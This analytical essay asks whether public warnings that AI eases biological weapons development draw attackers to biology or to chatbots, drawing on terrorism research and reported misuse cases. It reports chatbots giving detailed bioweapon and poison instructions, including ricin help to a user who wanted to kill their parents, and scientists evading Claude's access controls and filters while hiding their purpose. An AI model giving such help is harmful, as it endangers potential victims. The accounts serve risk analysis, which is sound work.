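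The source of a warning can affect whether even a well-informed reader believes it. In a September 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center, the national security analyst Peter Bergen recounts how officials in George W. Bush's administration exaggerated the danger of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and how little terrorists then achieved with such weapons. He still takes the current warnings seriously. He says they feel like "a dystopian reality rather than politicized hype" because they come from leaders of the AI industry rather than politicians. Bergen wants to prevent attacks, so his reaction is only indirect evidence of how an attacker would respond. But if the speaker's identity can sway somebody who has spent years studying false alarms, it could plausibly sway a would-be attacker without that background.

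A would-be attacker who thinks Amodei's warnings are marketing may discount what he says about danger, which would at least partly reduce any encouragement they give. Amodei's position also makes his reassurances about safeguards more credible, because his company runs the systems he is describing. A chief executive can therefore make biological weapons seem more feasible while making his own chatbot seem like a poor place to get help. Critics who publish transcripts to show that safeguards failed tend to make the chatbot seem more useful to an attacker.

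An enemy's warning can also be persuasive. A terrorist group has little reason to trust an American defence secretary's account of American policy, but it may learn where the United States is weak from the fears he expresses.

### Al-Qaeda's 1999 memo

The best-known documented case is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, sent to its military chief, Muhammad Atif, on 15 April 1999. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (2009). Al-Zawahiri wrote that the group became aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" that they were simple to produce. A month later he and Atif started a chemical and biological programme with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Pita and Gunaratna think he may have had in mind William Cohen, the US defence secretary,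 who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of a biological agent could kill half of Washington. The memo is good evidence that a terrorist leader noticed his enemies' warnings, drew the conclusion that critics of warnings fear, and acted on it. It does not identify the warning, and it cannot show that al-Qaeda would otherwise not have pursued biological weapons. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced the group's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Harmouch reports that al-Qaeda paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s, and an article from the Combating Terrorism Center says the group increased its chemical and biological work after moving to Afghanistan in 1996. Al-Zawahiri was also summarising a book he had been reading, and he reminded Atif of an earlier conversation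 about finding a specialist, so their interest began before the message. Bakerlee and Alexanian, who use the memo as their first example of an information hazard, therefore overstate the case slightly when they write that al-Qaeda only began pursuing biological weapons because of these warnings.

If al-Zawahiri's account is accurate, the word "repeatedly" suggests that no single warning persuaded him, and the later ones may have worked by making a familiar claim seem more credible. Glazzard and colleagues describe a similar effect among the public and officials. They use Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term "availability cascade" for the way a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A warning with no new facts might still have this effect on a would-be attacker. The formula covers this only if "something new" includes the fact that another credible person is worried,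 which presumably adds less each time.

### Why most attackers keep to familiar weapons

Research on how terrorists adopt technology suggests that c is very small for most of them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian describe terrorist groups as conservative about weapons. A new weapon that fails wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group, and the experiments needed to perfect it give the police more chances to discover the work. Few members are scientists, and existing methods work well enough. Guns and several kinds of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the last decade.

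Biological weapons compare badly with guns even for people who want to cause many deaths. Bergen points out that Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot 49 people dead at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, one of the leading biological weapons researchers in the United States, sent them. A would-be attacker who knows only these two cases has a strong reason to choose a gun.

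Glazzard and colleagues discuss two lists of what makes a weapon attractive to terrorists. In Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman's framework, terrorists prefer weapons that are, among other things, destructive, obtainable, uncomplicated, reliable and safe for the user. Audrey Kurth Cronin's similar list adds cheapness and maturity. Nobody has properly tested either list, but they help show how little of an attacker's choice a typical warning addresses. People who warn that AI makes biological weapons easier are saying that these weapons have become more obtainable and less complicated, and most add that they are destructive. Their warnings give an attacker no reason to think the weapon would be reliable or safe to use.

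Earlier warnings about cyberterrorism suggest that a warning can be prominent, authoritative and frequent without changing what most attackers do. In 2009 President Obama said that terrorists could cause mass disruption with "a few key strokes on the computer", and that al-Qaeda and other groups had spoken of wanting to do so. Computers were also far more familiar to most people than microbiology. Yet Glazzard and colleagues write that there has still not been a destructive cyberattack that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation. During the same period, terrorists were turning to knives and vehicles. Some may have tried a cyberattack and failed without anyone noticing, so this doesn't prove that the warnings had no effect.

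Publicity about biological attacks has had a clearer effect on hoaxers. Tucker (1999) found in *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* that incidents and hoaxes involving toxic or infectious agents had been rising since the Tokyo attack. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Bioterrorism Alleging Use of Anthrax and Interim Guidelines for Management* covers one series of anthrax threats, made by letter and telephone between October and December 1998, all of them hoaxes. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Motivations for Chemical and Biological Weapons Use* reports numerous copycat hoaxes after the 2001 letters but apparently no overall increase in bioterrorism. The hoaxers were probably reacting more to real attacks and the coverage of them than to warnings. Still, they had evidently learned that biological threats frighten people, and nearly all of them went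 no further than a hoax, which needs only an envelope or a telephone. This is what one would expect if e and u were substantial and c was tiny.

Terrorists seem much readier to adopt chatbots than biological weapons. Byman and Subrahmanian call them "capable adopters" who take up technology once it is cheap and widespread, as chatbots now are. They cite a charge sheet in which Indian investigators reportedly accuse a man linked to al-Qaeda's regional branch of using YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about explosives before a November 2025 bombing in Delhi. Bergen describes a 2026 study in which Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. The group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, with in-person training from members of the Islamic State, but not for any work on weapons of mass destruction. In both cases the attackers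 used chatbots for a kind of attack they already knew. People who already use chatbots at work and at home also probably don't need a warning to learn about them.

Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke reach a similar judgement in an analysis of the Islamic State for the Hudson Institute, another think tank. They find that AI makes the worst cases more severe but only moderately increases the severity of more likely ones, such as propaganda and planning, although small efficiency gains can build up over time.

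### The people for whom this may not hold

These findings mostly concern organisations with political aims, whose supporters might die in an epidemic along with everyone else. Byman and Subrahmanian say most of these groups have shown little interest in killing huge numbers of people with disease, and that even very violent groups usually want some political or symbolic result. Both writers are more worried about cults and nihilistic individuals who want mass death for its own sake. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the Tokyo attack, had scientists and engineers among its members and tried to make biological weapons. The FBI recently began using the term "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who act largely out of hatred of society. Many of them have no supporters to lose, so the usual reasons for keeping to guns and bombs are weaker for them.

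Harmouch disagrees that established groups have limited interest in biological weapons. She argues that al-Qaeda has wanted them for about three decades and failed to use them mainly because the United States and its allies kept destroying its laboratories and capturing its specialists. She cites books by senior figures, published in 2022 and 2023, that urge followers to acquire weapons of mass destruction as evidence that the group still wants them. Other scholars put more weight on the difficulty of the work in explaining the group's failure. But if Harmouch is right about al-Qaeda's intentions, warnings matter less to its choice of weapon, because its leaders decided long ago that they wanted biological weapons as an option. A warning could still affect when they try again and whether they ask a chatbot for help.

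An average taken across all would-be attackers can therefore be misleading. Suppose that the 1,000 people in the invented example are mostly conventional terrorists, and that c for them is really 0.005, which gives 0.1 added attempts. Now add 50 nihilists. Let e again be 0.1, but let u be 0.4 and c be 0.5, because they find the idea appealing and have little reason to hold back:

50 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1

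On these figures, 50 people account for ten times as many added attempts as the other 1,000. Research on terrorist groups provides little evidence about whether u and c are anywhere near that high for nihilists, or about how many nihilists there are. Most of them don't belong to an organisation and leave no archive of memos, although some talk to chatbots.

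## Who has asked chatbots about biological weapons, and why

For a person who acts alone, a chatbot conversation may be the closest equivalent to al-Zawahiri's memo. It is dated and keeps the questions in order, and people sometimes tell the chatbot why they are asking, so it could show that a warning had encouraged someone. The requests made public so far mostly show what people asked about, and seldom where they got the idea.

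The clearest evidence that warnings encourage attackers would be a suspect who cites one as the reason for choosing biology or a chatbot. Such a statement would be more credible if made before an arrest, because a person in custody has a motive to blame a newspaper or an AI company. Encouragement would also be more plausible if someone started asking about pathogens the same evening they read that AI makes biological weapons easier to build. If they had been interested in a poison for years before asking a chatbot about it, that would suggest the warnings were not the cause, even if they had read them.

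A rise in requests after publicity could also be evidence, provided that nothing else explains it. That condition is hard to meet, because a company can only count the requests it notices:

requests counted = users × requests per user × share noticed

Suppose a company counts 100 requests in the month before a warning and 300 in the month after (both figures are invented). If the number of users grew by half over the same period, and a new filter noticed twice as large a share of the requests, the count would have tripled anyway:

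100 × 1.5 × 2 = 300

The average user would be no more interested in biological weapons than before. A company that knew its user numbers and had tested its filter could correct the totals, but an outsider who sees only those totals cannot.

Even a real rise in questions would be evidence of interest rather than attempts. Some of the new questions would come from novelists, students and worried parents. In the formula for added attempts, the rise would provide evidence about e, the share of people who learn something new, and u, the share who then think an attack is feasible, but very little about c, the share who go on to do something practical.

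### Hundreds of questions to ChatGPT

On 25 July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons, and that it had given some of them detailed instructions. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) says the requests surged after OpenAI upgraded the chatbot in summer 2025. According to Pearl's *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026), the newspaper's sources were current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies, along with policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. OpenAI banned the users but did not report them to the authorities, and no US law required it to.

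OpenAI told the Journal that it alerts the police when it considers a request a credible real-world danger. If it followed that policy, its staff evidently decided that the people they banned were not credible threats. The staff may have been wrong about some of them. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian account of the investigation, reports that one user obtained instructions for making ricin, a potent plant toxin, and then said they wanted to kill their parents. The South Korean journalist Kim (2026), in *“부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술… AI의 섬뜩한 친절*, dates this request to early 2026.

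This case is frightening, but it has little to do with the worry that public warnings could encourage attackers. The user had two particular victims in mind, not a mass attack, and the motive was apparently private. Nothing in these accounts shows why the user thought of ricin, which has appeared in news stories and television dramas for years, or why the user turned to ChatGPT, though plenty of people now ask it about all kinds of things.

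OpenAI also said that most of the requests concerned poisons, though some users asked about pathogens. Prominent warnings since 2023 have focused on pathogens and pandemics, so someone inspired by one of them would presumably ask about a disease. People were also interested in poisons long before anyone warned about chatbots. The large share of poison questions is therefore evidence that something other than the warnings prompted most of these users. This evidence is modest because someone who becomes interested in biology through a pandemic warning may soon decide that a toxin looks easier.

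The figure of "hundreds" is hard to interpret because, as Pearl notes, the Journal did not fully explain how OpenAI detected the requests. Hundreds would be a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, and surely more people than that have asked about biological weapons out of curiosity. The figure probably counts conversations that staff noticed and thought serious. If so, it depends heavily on how hard they were looking.

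### Publicity, a better model or a better filter

OpenAI made public statements about biological risk in June and July 2025, the same months as the upgrade and shortly before GPT-5 appeared in August. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI had internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding troubling answers after the release, but the company lowered the model's risk rating that autumn.

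These dates fit several explanations for the surge, including that the warnings caused it. Each explanation should leave a somewhat different pattern in OpenAI's records.

| Possible cause | Pattern it should leave | What has become public |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | A jump within days of a widely read warning, largest where the coverage was heaviest, then a decline | A surge in roughly the right season; at least one request came months later |
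| A better model | A rise that begins at release and lasts, with more follow-up questions | The surge followed the upgrade |
| Fewer refusals | Longer conversations from about the same number of people | Executives reportedly told staff that models should not refuse too often |
| Better detection | A jump on the day a new filter starts, with no change in what people ask | OpenAI added closer monitoring of biology in July 2025 |
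| People testing limits | A short burst after each release or news story, mostly from users who ask once or twice | A reporter did this while covering OpenAI's June warning |
| More users | A gradual rise in questions on every subject | Staff at several companies noticed more questions about mass violence in general |

The effects of closer monitoring are especially hard to separate from those of publicity, because the same decision can lead to both. When a company decides that a model may be dangerous in biology, it tells the public and starts watching conversations about biology more closely. The company should then find more suspicious requests soon after the announcement, even if nobody outside the company reads it. The problem will recur each time a new model crosses a published risk threshold.

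The executives' reported instruction about refusals, which was meant to avoid blocking health researchers, also makes it harder to judge users' intentions from their conversations. Of two people with the same intentions, one may give up after a single refused message, while the other gets an answer and asks ten more questions. Staff would find much more to worry about in the second conversation.

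A warning led to at least one request, though from a harmless source. A ZME Science writer covering OpenAI's June 2025 statement asked ChatGPT for help creating biological weapons to see what would happen, and ChatGPT refused. The New York Times also tested chatbots for its April 2026 report. Pearl reads the Journal's account as strongly implying that the hundreds of users it describes were real customers rather than OpenAI's own testers. Some could still have been journalists, academics or teenagers who had seen a headline and wanted to find out whether it was true. A warning could easily cause a visible rise in requests that came almost entirely from such people.

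If warnings about biology had caused the surge, requests about biology should have risen much faster than requests about guns or bombs. CybersecAsia reports that, according to current and former employees at major AI companies and outside specialists, questions about mass violence had increased more broadly. This makes a general cause more likely, such as growing use of chatbots or closer monitoring overall. An additional effect on biology can't be ruled out, because nobody has published the rates for biology and other violence side by side.

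OpenAI could probably learn much more from its existing records. Running the same filter over conversations from before and after each announcement would remove the effect of better detection. OpenAI could then exclude people who asked only once and examine the rest day by day.

The Journal's own investigation created a better opportunity, because news of it reached different countries on different days. Kim's article appeared in South Korea on 27 July 2026, and Digi.no's in Norway on 3 August. If requests in Korean jumped in the last days of July and requests in Norwegian jumped a week later, publicity would be the natural explanation, since new models and filters usually reach both countries at about the same time. Norway may produce too few requests in a week for this comparison to work, and many Norwegians read American news in English. But the method would work better with larger countries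 and several warnings, and it doesn't require guessing anyone's motives.

### The scientists in Anthropic's report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases in which users of Claude did work that could support the development of biological weapons. All of them were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. They got around the controls that block customers in countries Anthropic does not serve, and some also disguised what their research was for.

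The first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on a virus that infects people. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The text suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to an unauthorised service with dozens of life scientists among its customers. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

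In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how an animal virus adapts to new hosts. Anthropic's filters limited this person to its weakest models, and the company judged the models' help to be mainly clerical. The third case was another grant application, for work on a different group of viruses. Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour. The other two cases concerned venoms and toxins. One researcher was openly looking for painkillers and other medicines, in a programme that could also have produced harmful compounds. The other was redesigning toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

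The scientists worked on biology because it was already their job, and most of the projects had government funding or a link to a state laboratory. They used Claude for help that any researcher might want, such as reading the literature, planning experiments, analysing data and writing funding applications. Their choice of biology and their use of Claude can both be explained without warnings about AI.

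Some of them may not have known what their work was for. Anthropic compares them to the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. In a programme like that, someone more senior than the person typing the question has chosen to pursue biological weapons, and that senior person may never use a chatbot.

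Novices inspired by a warning would look quite different. Anthropic observes that open malice often suggests an unsophisticated user, since more capable people can hide their intent. A novice who had just read that chatbots help with biological weapons might well ask for one outright. The filter would probably block the request, the company might ban the account, and the episode would be too ordinary to publish. Anthropic says that its published cases are its most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse. The absence of an inspired novice among five such cases is therefore to be expected, whether or not such people exist.

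Anthropic's search methods also affected what it found. In one exercise, it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and identified about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Such a search is well suited to finding government scientists, but it would miss a lonely person using an ordinary account at home in a country where Claude is available.

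The first two cases are somewhat reassuring about novices, at least on Anthropic's own products. Anthropic designed its biology filters mainly to keep beginners away from information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and the filters worked as intended in both cases. Someone who gets the idea of a biological attack from the news is likely to ask about exactly those weapons. The professionals are harder to deal with because their questions resemble those of people developing vaccines and drugs, so Anthropic wants to restrict its most advanced biology help to approved users.

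The scientists seem to have paid attention to the company's defences. Anthropic says the researcher in the second case was aware of the need for a covert identity, and the operator in the first knew that the filters annoyed customers. Publicity about monitoring could have contributed to this, although people in a country without legal access to Claude have to hide their location anyway.

Anthropic treats the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely evade its controls, but not as evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. It says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of its products' potential misuse for biological weapons. (The Journal had revealed OpenAI's cases two months earlier, but got its information from individuals.) By publishing, Anthropic issued another specific warning. It did not name the countries, the institutions,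 or the exact agents and techniques, but it described several of the viruses in general terms and named the versions of Claude that people had used.

### The Gujarat suspect

The case closest to what critics of warnings fear comes from India. In 2025, police in Gujarat arrested a physician and accused him of plotting an attack for the Islamic State and trying to make ricin. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and from AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, the information he wanted was already available online. Google said it did not know enough to comment.

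If the accusation is true, the doctor was involved in a terrorist plot, chose a biological toxin and used a chatbot. Neither the investigator nor the companies said why he chose ricin or used AI, and he has not publicly said that a warning led him to do either.

His interest in ricin needs no special explanation. In 2003, years before chatbots, a militant in Britain with links to al-Qaeda tried to make it, and in 2018 German authorities uncovered a similar attempt by an Islamic State supporter in Cologne. A jihadist looking for an unusual weapon in 2025 would have found ricin in his own movement's history. A medical education would also have made a toxin less intimidating to him than to most people. Neither the doctor nor the two earlier plotters managed to use ricin as a weapon.

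His use of AI may have been even less deliberate. Google now places AI-written answers above the results of many ordinary searches, so a person who looks up a poison can read one without having been drawn to AI by a warning or anything else. Using ChatGPT is a more deliberate choice, but it was not an unusual one for a professional in his thirties in 2025.

*From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) considers how chatbots might speed up the step from wanting to carry out a toxin attack to having a workable plot. That step seems the right place to look for AI's influence on the Gujarat case. If the doctor had already decided on violence and on ricin, a chatbot could only have affected how far he got. The case would then be one of uplift, or attempted uplift, and would have no bearing on whether warnings draw people to biological weapons.

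The police may be able to find out more from the doctor's phone or computer, since these devices usually keep a dated history of what their owner searched for and read. If he had opened articles about AI and biological weapons shortly before he first looked up ricin, that would be the first real example supporting the worry about warnings. The case would count slightly against that worry if he had been reading about ricin since medical school. Investigators have little reason to check, because a prosecutor needs to prove what a suspect planned, not where he got the idea.

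### Twelve plots in Europe and North America

*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It also analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots played a part. Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, who did the research, looked at practical help with attacks and left out the much more common use of AI for propaganda.

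In late August, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack. The police allege that the suspect used AI in the possible planning, but they have released few other details. School attacks are a familiar kind of violence that happens without warnings about biological weapons, and no public information explains how the suspect came to use AI.

The share of the twelve plots that involved biology cannot show that AI, or publicity about AI, pushed plotters towards biology, because the list includes only plots in which a chatbot played some part. Finding out whether such plotters choose biology unusually often would require comparing them with plotters from the same years who did not use AI. The sample is also so small that reclassifying one plot changes the share by more than eight percentage points.

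A collection like this is better at showing that extremists use chatbots than at explaining how they started using them. ICCT refers to research on extremists who teach one another how to get chatbots to comply with their requests. People could come to the same chatbot through friends and online groups or through the news, and their conversations with it would look alike. The collection excludes the Gujarat case because of where it happened, and it also excludes the organisation researchers have learned most about.

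### What former Boko Haram members said

Antonia Juelich's study of Boko Haram is unusual because she asked former members directly how the group came to use AI, including who had introduced the militants to the tools, according to Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Both main factions had used AI for planning attacks, for security and for reviewing past missions, and they had adopted it faster than earlier analysts believed.

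The group learned about AI mostly from other militants. The Islamic State introduced it through training, and ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's finding that specialised units and internal courses then made its use routine. This is a well-documented way for militants to learn about chatbots without a senator's hearing or an AI company's press briefing. A warning could conceivably have helped introduce the trainers to chatbots, but so could the ordinary publicity that made chatbots famous everywhere else.

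The former fighters also explained why they liked AI. "Trial and error can kill you," one told Juelich. "AI gives you accuracy." Another called AI "a human robot" and said that a user could type or speak a question and get a detailed answer. Someone could find AI useful for these reasons without believing that it is an existential threat or that its makers are afraid of it.

One episode in the study resembles the process that critics of warnings describe, though it didn't involve biology. Fighters from one faction wanted to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that they could clear trenches, and they used AI to learn how. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen of them died in training and eight made the jump. A publicly available film gave them the idea, a chatbot seemed to offer a way to carry it out, and they persisted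 despite the deaths. The idea can evidently come from anywhere, but this film showed a concrete stunt that solved a problem the fighters already had. A general warning about biological weapons doesn't show what success would look like or solve a problem for an attacker.

Some of the former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes Juelich's argument that the group's openness to such weapons and its enthusiasm for AI deserve more attention from policymakers and developers. She wants people to take seriously the possibility that terrorists will seek AI's help with chemical and biological weapons. She acknowledges that her research has limits and that AI may so far be helping such groups only with planning and troubleshooting.

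Her findings support the claim that a violent group can take up AI quickly, but they offer less support for the fear that such a group will combine its interest in AI with an interest in mass-casualty weapons. Boko Haram had the chatbots, the training and at least some past interest in mass killing, but its members used AI for explosives, tactics and motorcycles. The interviews do not show where the group's earlier interest in mass-casualty weapons came from, though it clearly did not depend on AI.

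The people Juelich interviewed were mid-level commanders and technical specialists whose involvement ended in 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI began to announce that particular products might be dangerous in biology. They knew only much weaker models. They could have heard the more general warnings of 2023, but their accounts don't show how a group would react to the louder and more specific ones that followed.

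### People missing from these records

Each of these sources covers a different group of the people who might matter, and none was set up to study the effect of warnings. AI companies see only their own users. If one chatbot refuses a question and the person moves to another, each company has only part of the record, and neither has any record of someone who runs an open-weight model at home. Bans make this worse, because the company cannot see what a banned user goes on to do elsewhere.

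Police records overrepresent careless and talkative plotters, because people who confide in friends, buy conspicuous supplies or keep incriminating chats are easier to catch. Police never learn of plotters who lose interest after a week, as may usually happen with ideas picked up from the news, or of people deterred by a warning that described the obstacles or the monitoring. The publicly known cases therefore mainly involve people who were persistent enough to act and careless enough to get caught.

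Interviews are also biased, because the people who talk have left the group and survived. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich describes how hard it is to get people to talk and how much trust it takes, even though she had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade before the study. No comparable body of interviews exists for nihilistic individuals, and there is no obvious community of former members through which to find them.

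Newspapers also favour striking cases. A former employee who speaks to a reporter is more likely to remember the user who wanted to kill their parents than the many who wanted to settle a bet. Because AI is currently newsworthy, police and journalists are more likely to mention a chatbot than a library book or a web search, even when a suspect used all three.

These gaps affect how much weight to give the fact that none of the suspects or users described here cites a warning. Suppose that warnings had encouraged one in ten of the people who pursue biological weapons, and that one in four of those left some trace of it that became public. Both figures are invented, and the first would be an alarming result if it were true. The chance that any single case contained such a trace would be:

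0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025

It would take about 40 cases, on average, to find one person who said a warning had encouraged them. With five cases, the chance of finding none would still be about 88 per cent. The number of publicly known plots that involve both biology and a chatbot is far below 40, so we cannot tell from the lack of a confession whether warnings do this much harm or none. A much larger effect is less likely, because if warnings had encouraged most of these people and most of them had said so, somebody would probably have noticed by now.

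More cases would be useful only if someone asked the users how they first heard that a chatbot might help, as Juelich did in Nigeria. Digi.no reports that Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill in May 2026 that would require AI companies to pass evidence of dangerous threats to the government. Under a law like that, the police might reach some of these users before they had done more than ask a chatbot, with their search histories intact, and could then ask them that question.

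## How much another warning adds to what people already know

According to the saturation argument, another warning about AI and biological weapons would inform almost nobody. An audience is saturated when most of it already knows a message, so repeating the message changes little. After COVID-19, everyone knows that a pandemic can bring much of the world to a halt, and more than a billion people use chatbots. Someone who knew that disease can kill millions, and who already asked a chatbot about everything else, could connect the two on their own. If that person later told the police how they got the idea, they might not mention a warning.

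If the argument is right, it puts a ceiling on e, the share of would-be attackers who learn something new from a warning. Let k be the share who already know the message, and r the share of the others whom the warning reaches:

e = (1 − k) × r

If, to use invented figures, 90 per cent of would-be attackers already know the message, e cannot be higher than 0.1, even if the warning reaches everyone else. If 99 per cent know it, e cannot be higher than 0.01. The argument therefore depends on k, which in turn depends on what counts as the message.

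"AI makes biological weapons easier to build" combines five pieces of knowledge: pandemics kill people on a huge scale, people can use biology as a weapon, chatbots answer technical questions, chatbots can help build biological weapons, and a particular named chatbot can help now. Someone could know the first three for years without thinking of the fourth.

### What people know, piece by piece

Almost all adults already know that a pandemic can do enormous damage, so a warning about AI can't add much to that knowledge. COVID-19 killed over a million people in the United States alone, and *Going Viral* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek, 2022) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that the pandemic would cost the world economy $12.5 trillion by 2024.

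Most people have also heard that biology can be a weapon, though they don't talk about it much. *Infodemic Signal Detection During the COVID-19 Pandemic* counted 326,000 uses of the phrase "biological weapon" on public social media during 2020, against 141 million mentions of COVID-19 vaccines. Conspiracy theories about the origin of the virus kept people using the phrase. The Daily Signal's *Less Than 1 in 10 Say the US Is Fully Prepared* reported a poll of 800 registered American voters in which bioterrorism was among the concerns that outranked Russia, China and border security. An advocacy group paid for the poll, but voters could hardly have ranked bioterrorism so high if they were unfamiliar with the idea.

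Knowledge of what chatbots can do is still spreading. Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 37 per cent of American adults had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, and that a third never used such tools. Eleven months later, the share who had used them for this kind of research had risen to 51 per cent, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). Nearly half of adults therefore still lacked the experience that the saturation argument depends on. Would-be attackers may well be ahead of the average, since many of them are young and spend a lot of time online.

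The fourth piece, that chatbots can help with biological weapons, matters most here, and the surveys on it are poor. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports a September 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, of whom 63 per cent said AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, 17 per cent said it could not and 20 per cent were unsure. But the question listed biological, chemical, radioactive and nuclear weapons and the blackmail of users as examples of danger. Someone who had worried only about blackmail would have said yes, and so would someone who first met the idea of AI-assisted weapons in the question and found it believable.

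The AI Policy Institute (AIPI, 2026) told poll respondents that government tests of new models would focus on risks such as help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. A poll like this is itself a small general warning, because everyone who reads the question is told that a model might help with a biological weapon. To find out what people knew beforehand, a pollster would have to ask an open question, such as which dangers of AI come to mind, and count how many people mention biology unprompted.

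Expert warnings about AI and biology seem to have made almost no impression on the public, according to *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Seismic, a non-profit organisation, asked 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland about AI's likely effects over the next five years. They expected its greatest benefit to be in "biosecurity and pandemic prevention", a result the post presents as surprising. Respondents with high incomes, who might be expected to follow AI news more closely, were even more hopeful.

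The post also gives a reason for doubt, which is that most people probably took the phrase to mean help with the next COVID-19. There is no contradiction in expecting AI to speed up vaccines while knowing that it might help a terrorist. The answers are also getting old. They probably come from the survey behind Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), published that July, a year before The Wall Street Journal's investigation of ChatGPT. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone had already heard the warning by then. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, also thinks that the issue escapes most Americans, as Gross reported in *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats*. (Hansen's job is to raise awareness, so he has some reason to think it low.)

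Pollsters don't seem to have asked about the fifth piece, whether people could name a chatbot that would help. Probably very few could. To find out, a person would have to follow news about particular products closely or try several of them, and start again whenever a company released a new model or changed its safeguards.

The argument that another warning adds little to what people already know is strong for a warning that pandemics are terrible, and fairly strong for one that terrorists might use disease. It is much weaker for a warning that chatbots help terrorists do this, and it hardly applies to a specific warning about a product.

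### The pandemic as a test

If knowing what disease can do were enough to draw attackers to biology, COVID-19 should have drawn them in large numbers, because it demonstrated the danger far more clearly than any senator or chief executive has. In *The COVID-19 Pandemic*, first published online in 2021, Koblentz and Kiesel (2024) asked whether the pandemic would inspire terrorist groups to consider biological weapons in the hope of repeating its effects. They compared recent developments among extremists with the views of three camps of experts, whom they call optimists, pessimists and pragmatists.

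*Viruses and Violence* (Kiesel, 2020) describes far-right social media users who urged anyone with COVID-19 to spread it in places of worship, government buildings and minority neighbourhoods. Some gave the virus an affectionate nickname, which appeared more than 13,000 times on the message board 4chan in February and March 2020. Interactions with the nickname rose by 375 per cent on Reddit and by 1,920 per cent on Facebook. The word had no other meaning before the pandemic, so the count must have started very low, which makes large percentage increases easier to reach.

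Attempts were much rarer and cruder. Kiesel found one jihadist plot, in Tunisia, where police arrested two men for encouraging infected people to get close to the security forces. One admitted that he had tried to carry out the plan but said security measures had stopped him. The American neo-Nazi Timothy Wilson was a more serious danger. Before the pandemic he had been planning a car bombing and had considered a synagogue, an Islamic centre and a nuclear plant as targets. In March 2020 he still planned to use a bomb, but the pandemic led him to bring the attack forward and choose a hospital instead, because he expected more impact and media attention there.

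Other attackers who reacted to the pandemic also used familiar weapons. *Terrorist Attacks Against COVID-19-Related Targets during the Pandemic Year 2020* (De Cauwer, Barten and colleagues, 2023) identified 165 such attacks in the Global Terrorism Database, which killed 32 people. In 105 of them, attackers set fire to mobile phone masts, apparently because of a conspiracy theory that linked 5G signals to the virus. Guns caused most of the deaths. De Cauwer and colleagues searched for attacks on hospitals, health workers, officials and other targets connected with the pandemic response, not for attempts to spread the disease, and the database leaves out threats and plots that never got under way. But the study shows that an event can inspire many attacks within months without changing the weapons attackers use.

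Ackerman and colleagues rated each combination of terrorist ideology and type of biological weapon from very low to very high as it stood at the end of 2019, then asked which ratings the pandemic had changed. Most of the changes were a single step up or down, and the only agents whose ratings changed were contagious ones. They concluded that the pandemic "probably has not moved the needle much" and described their results as very close to those of Koblentz and Kiesel.

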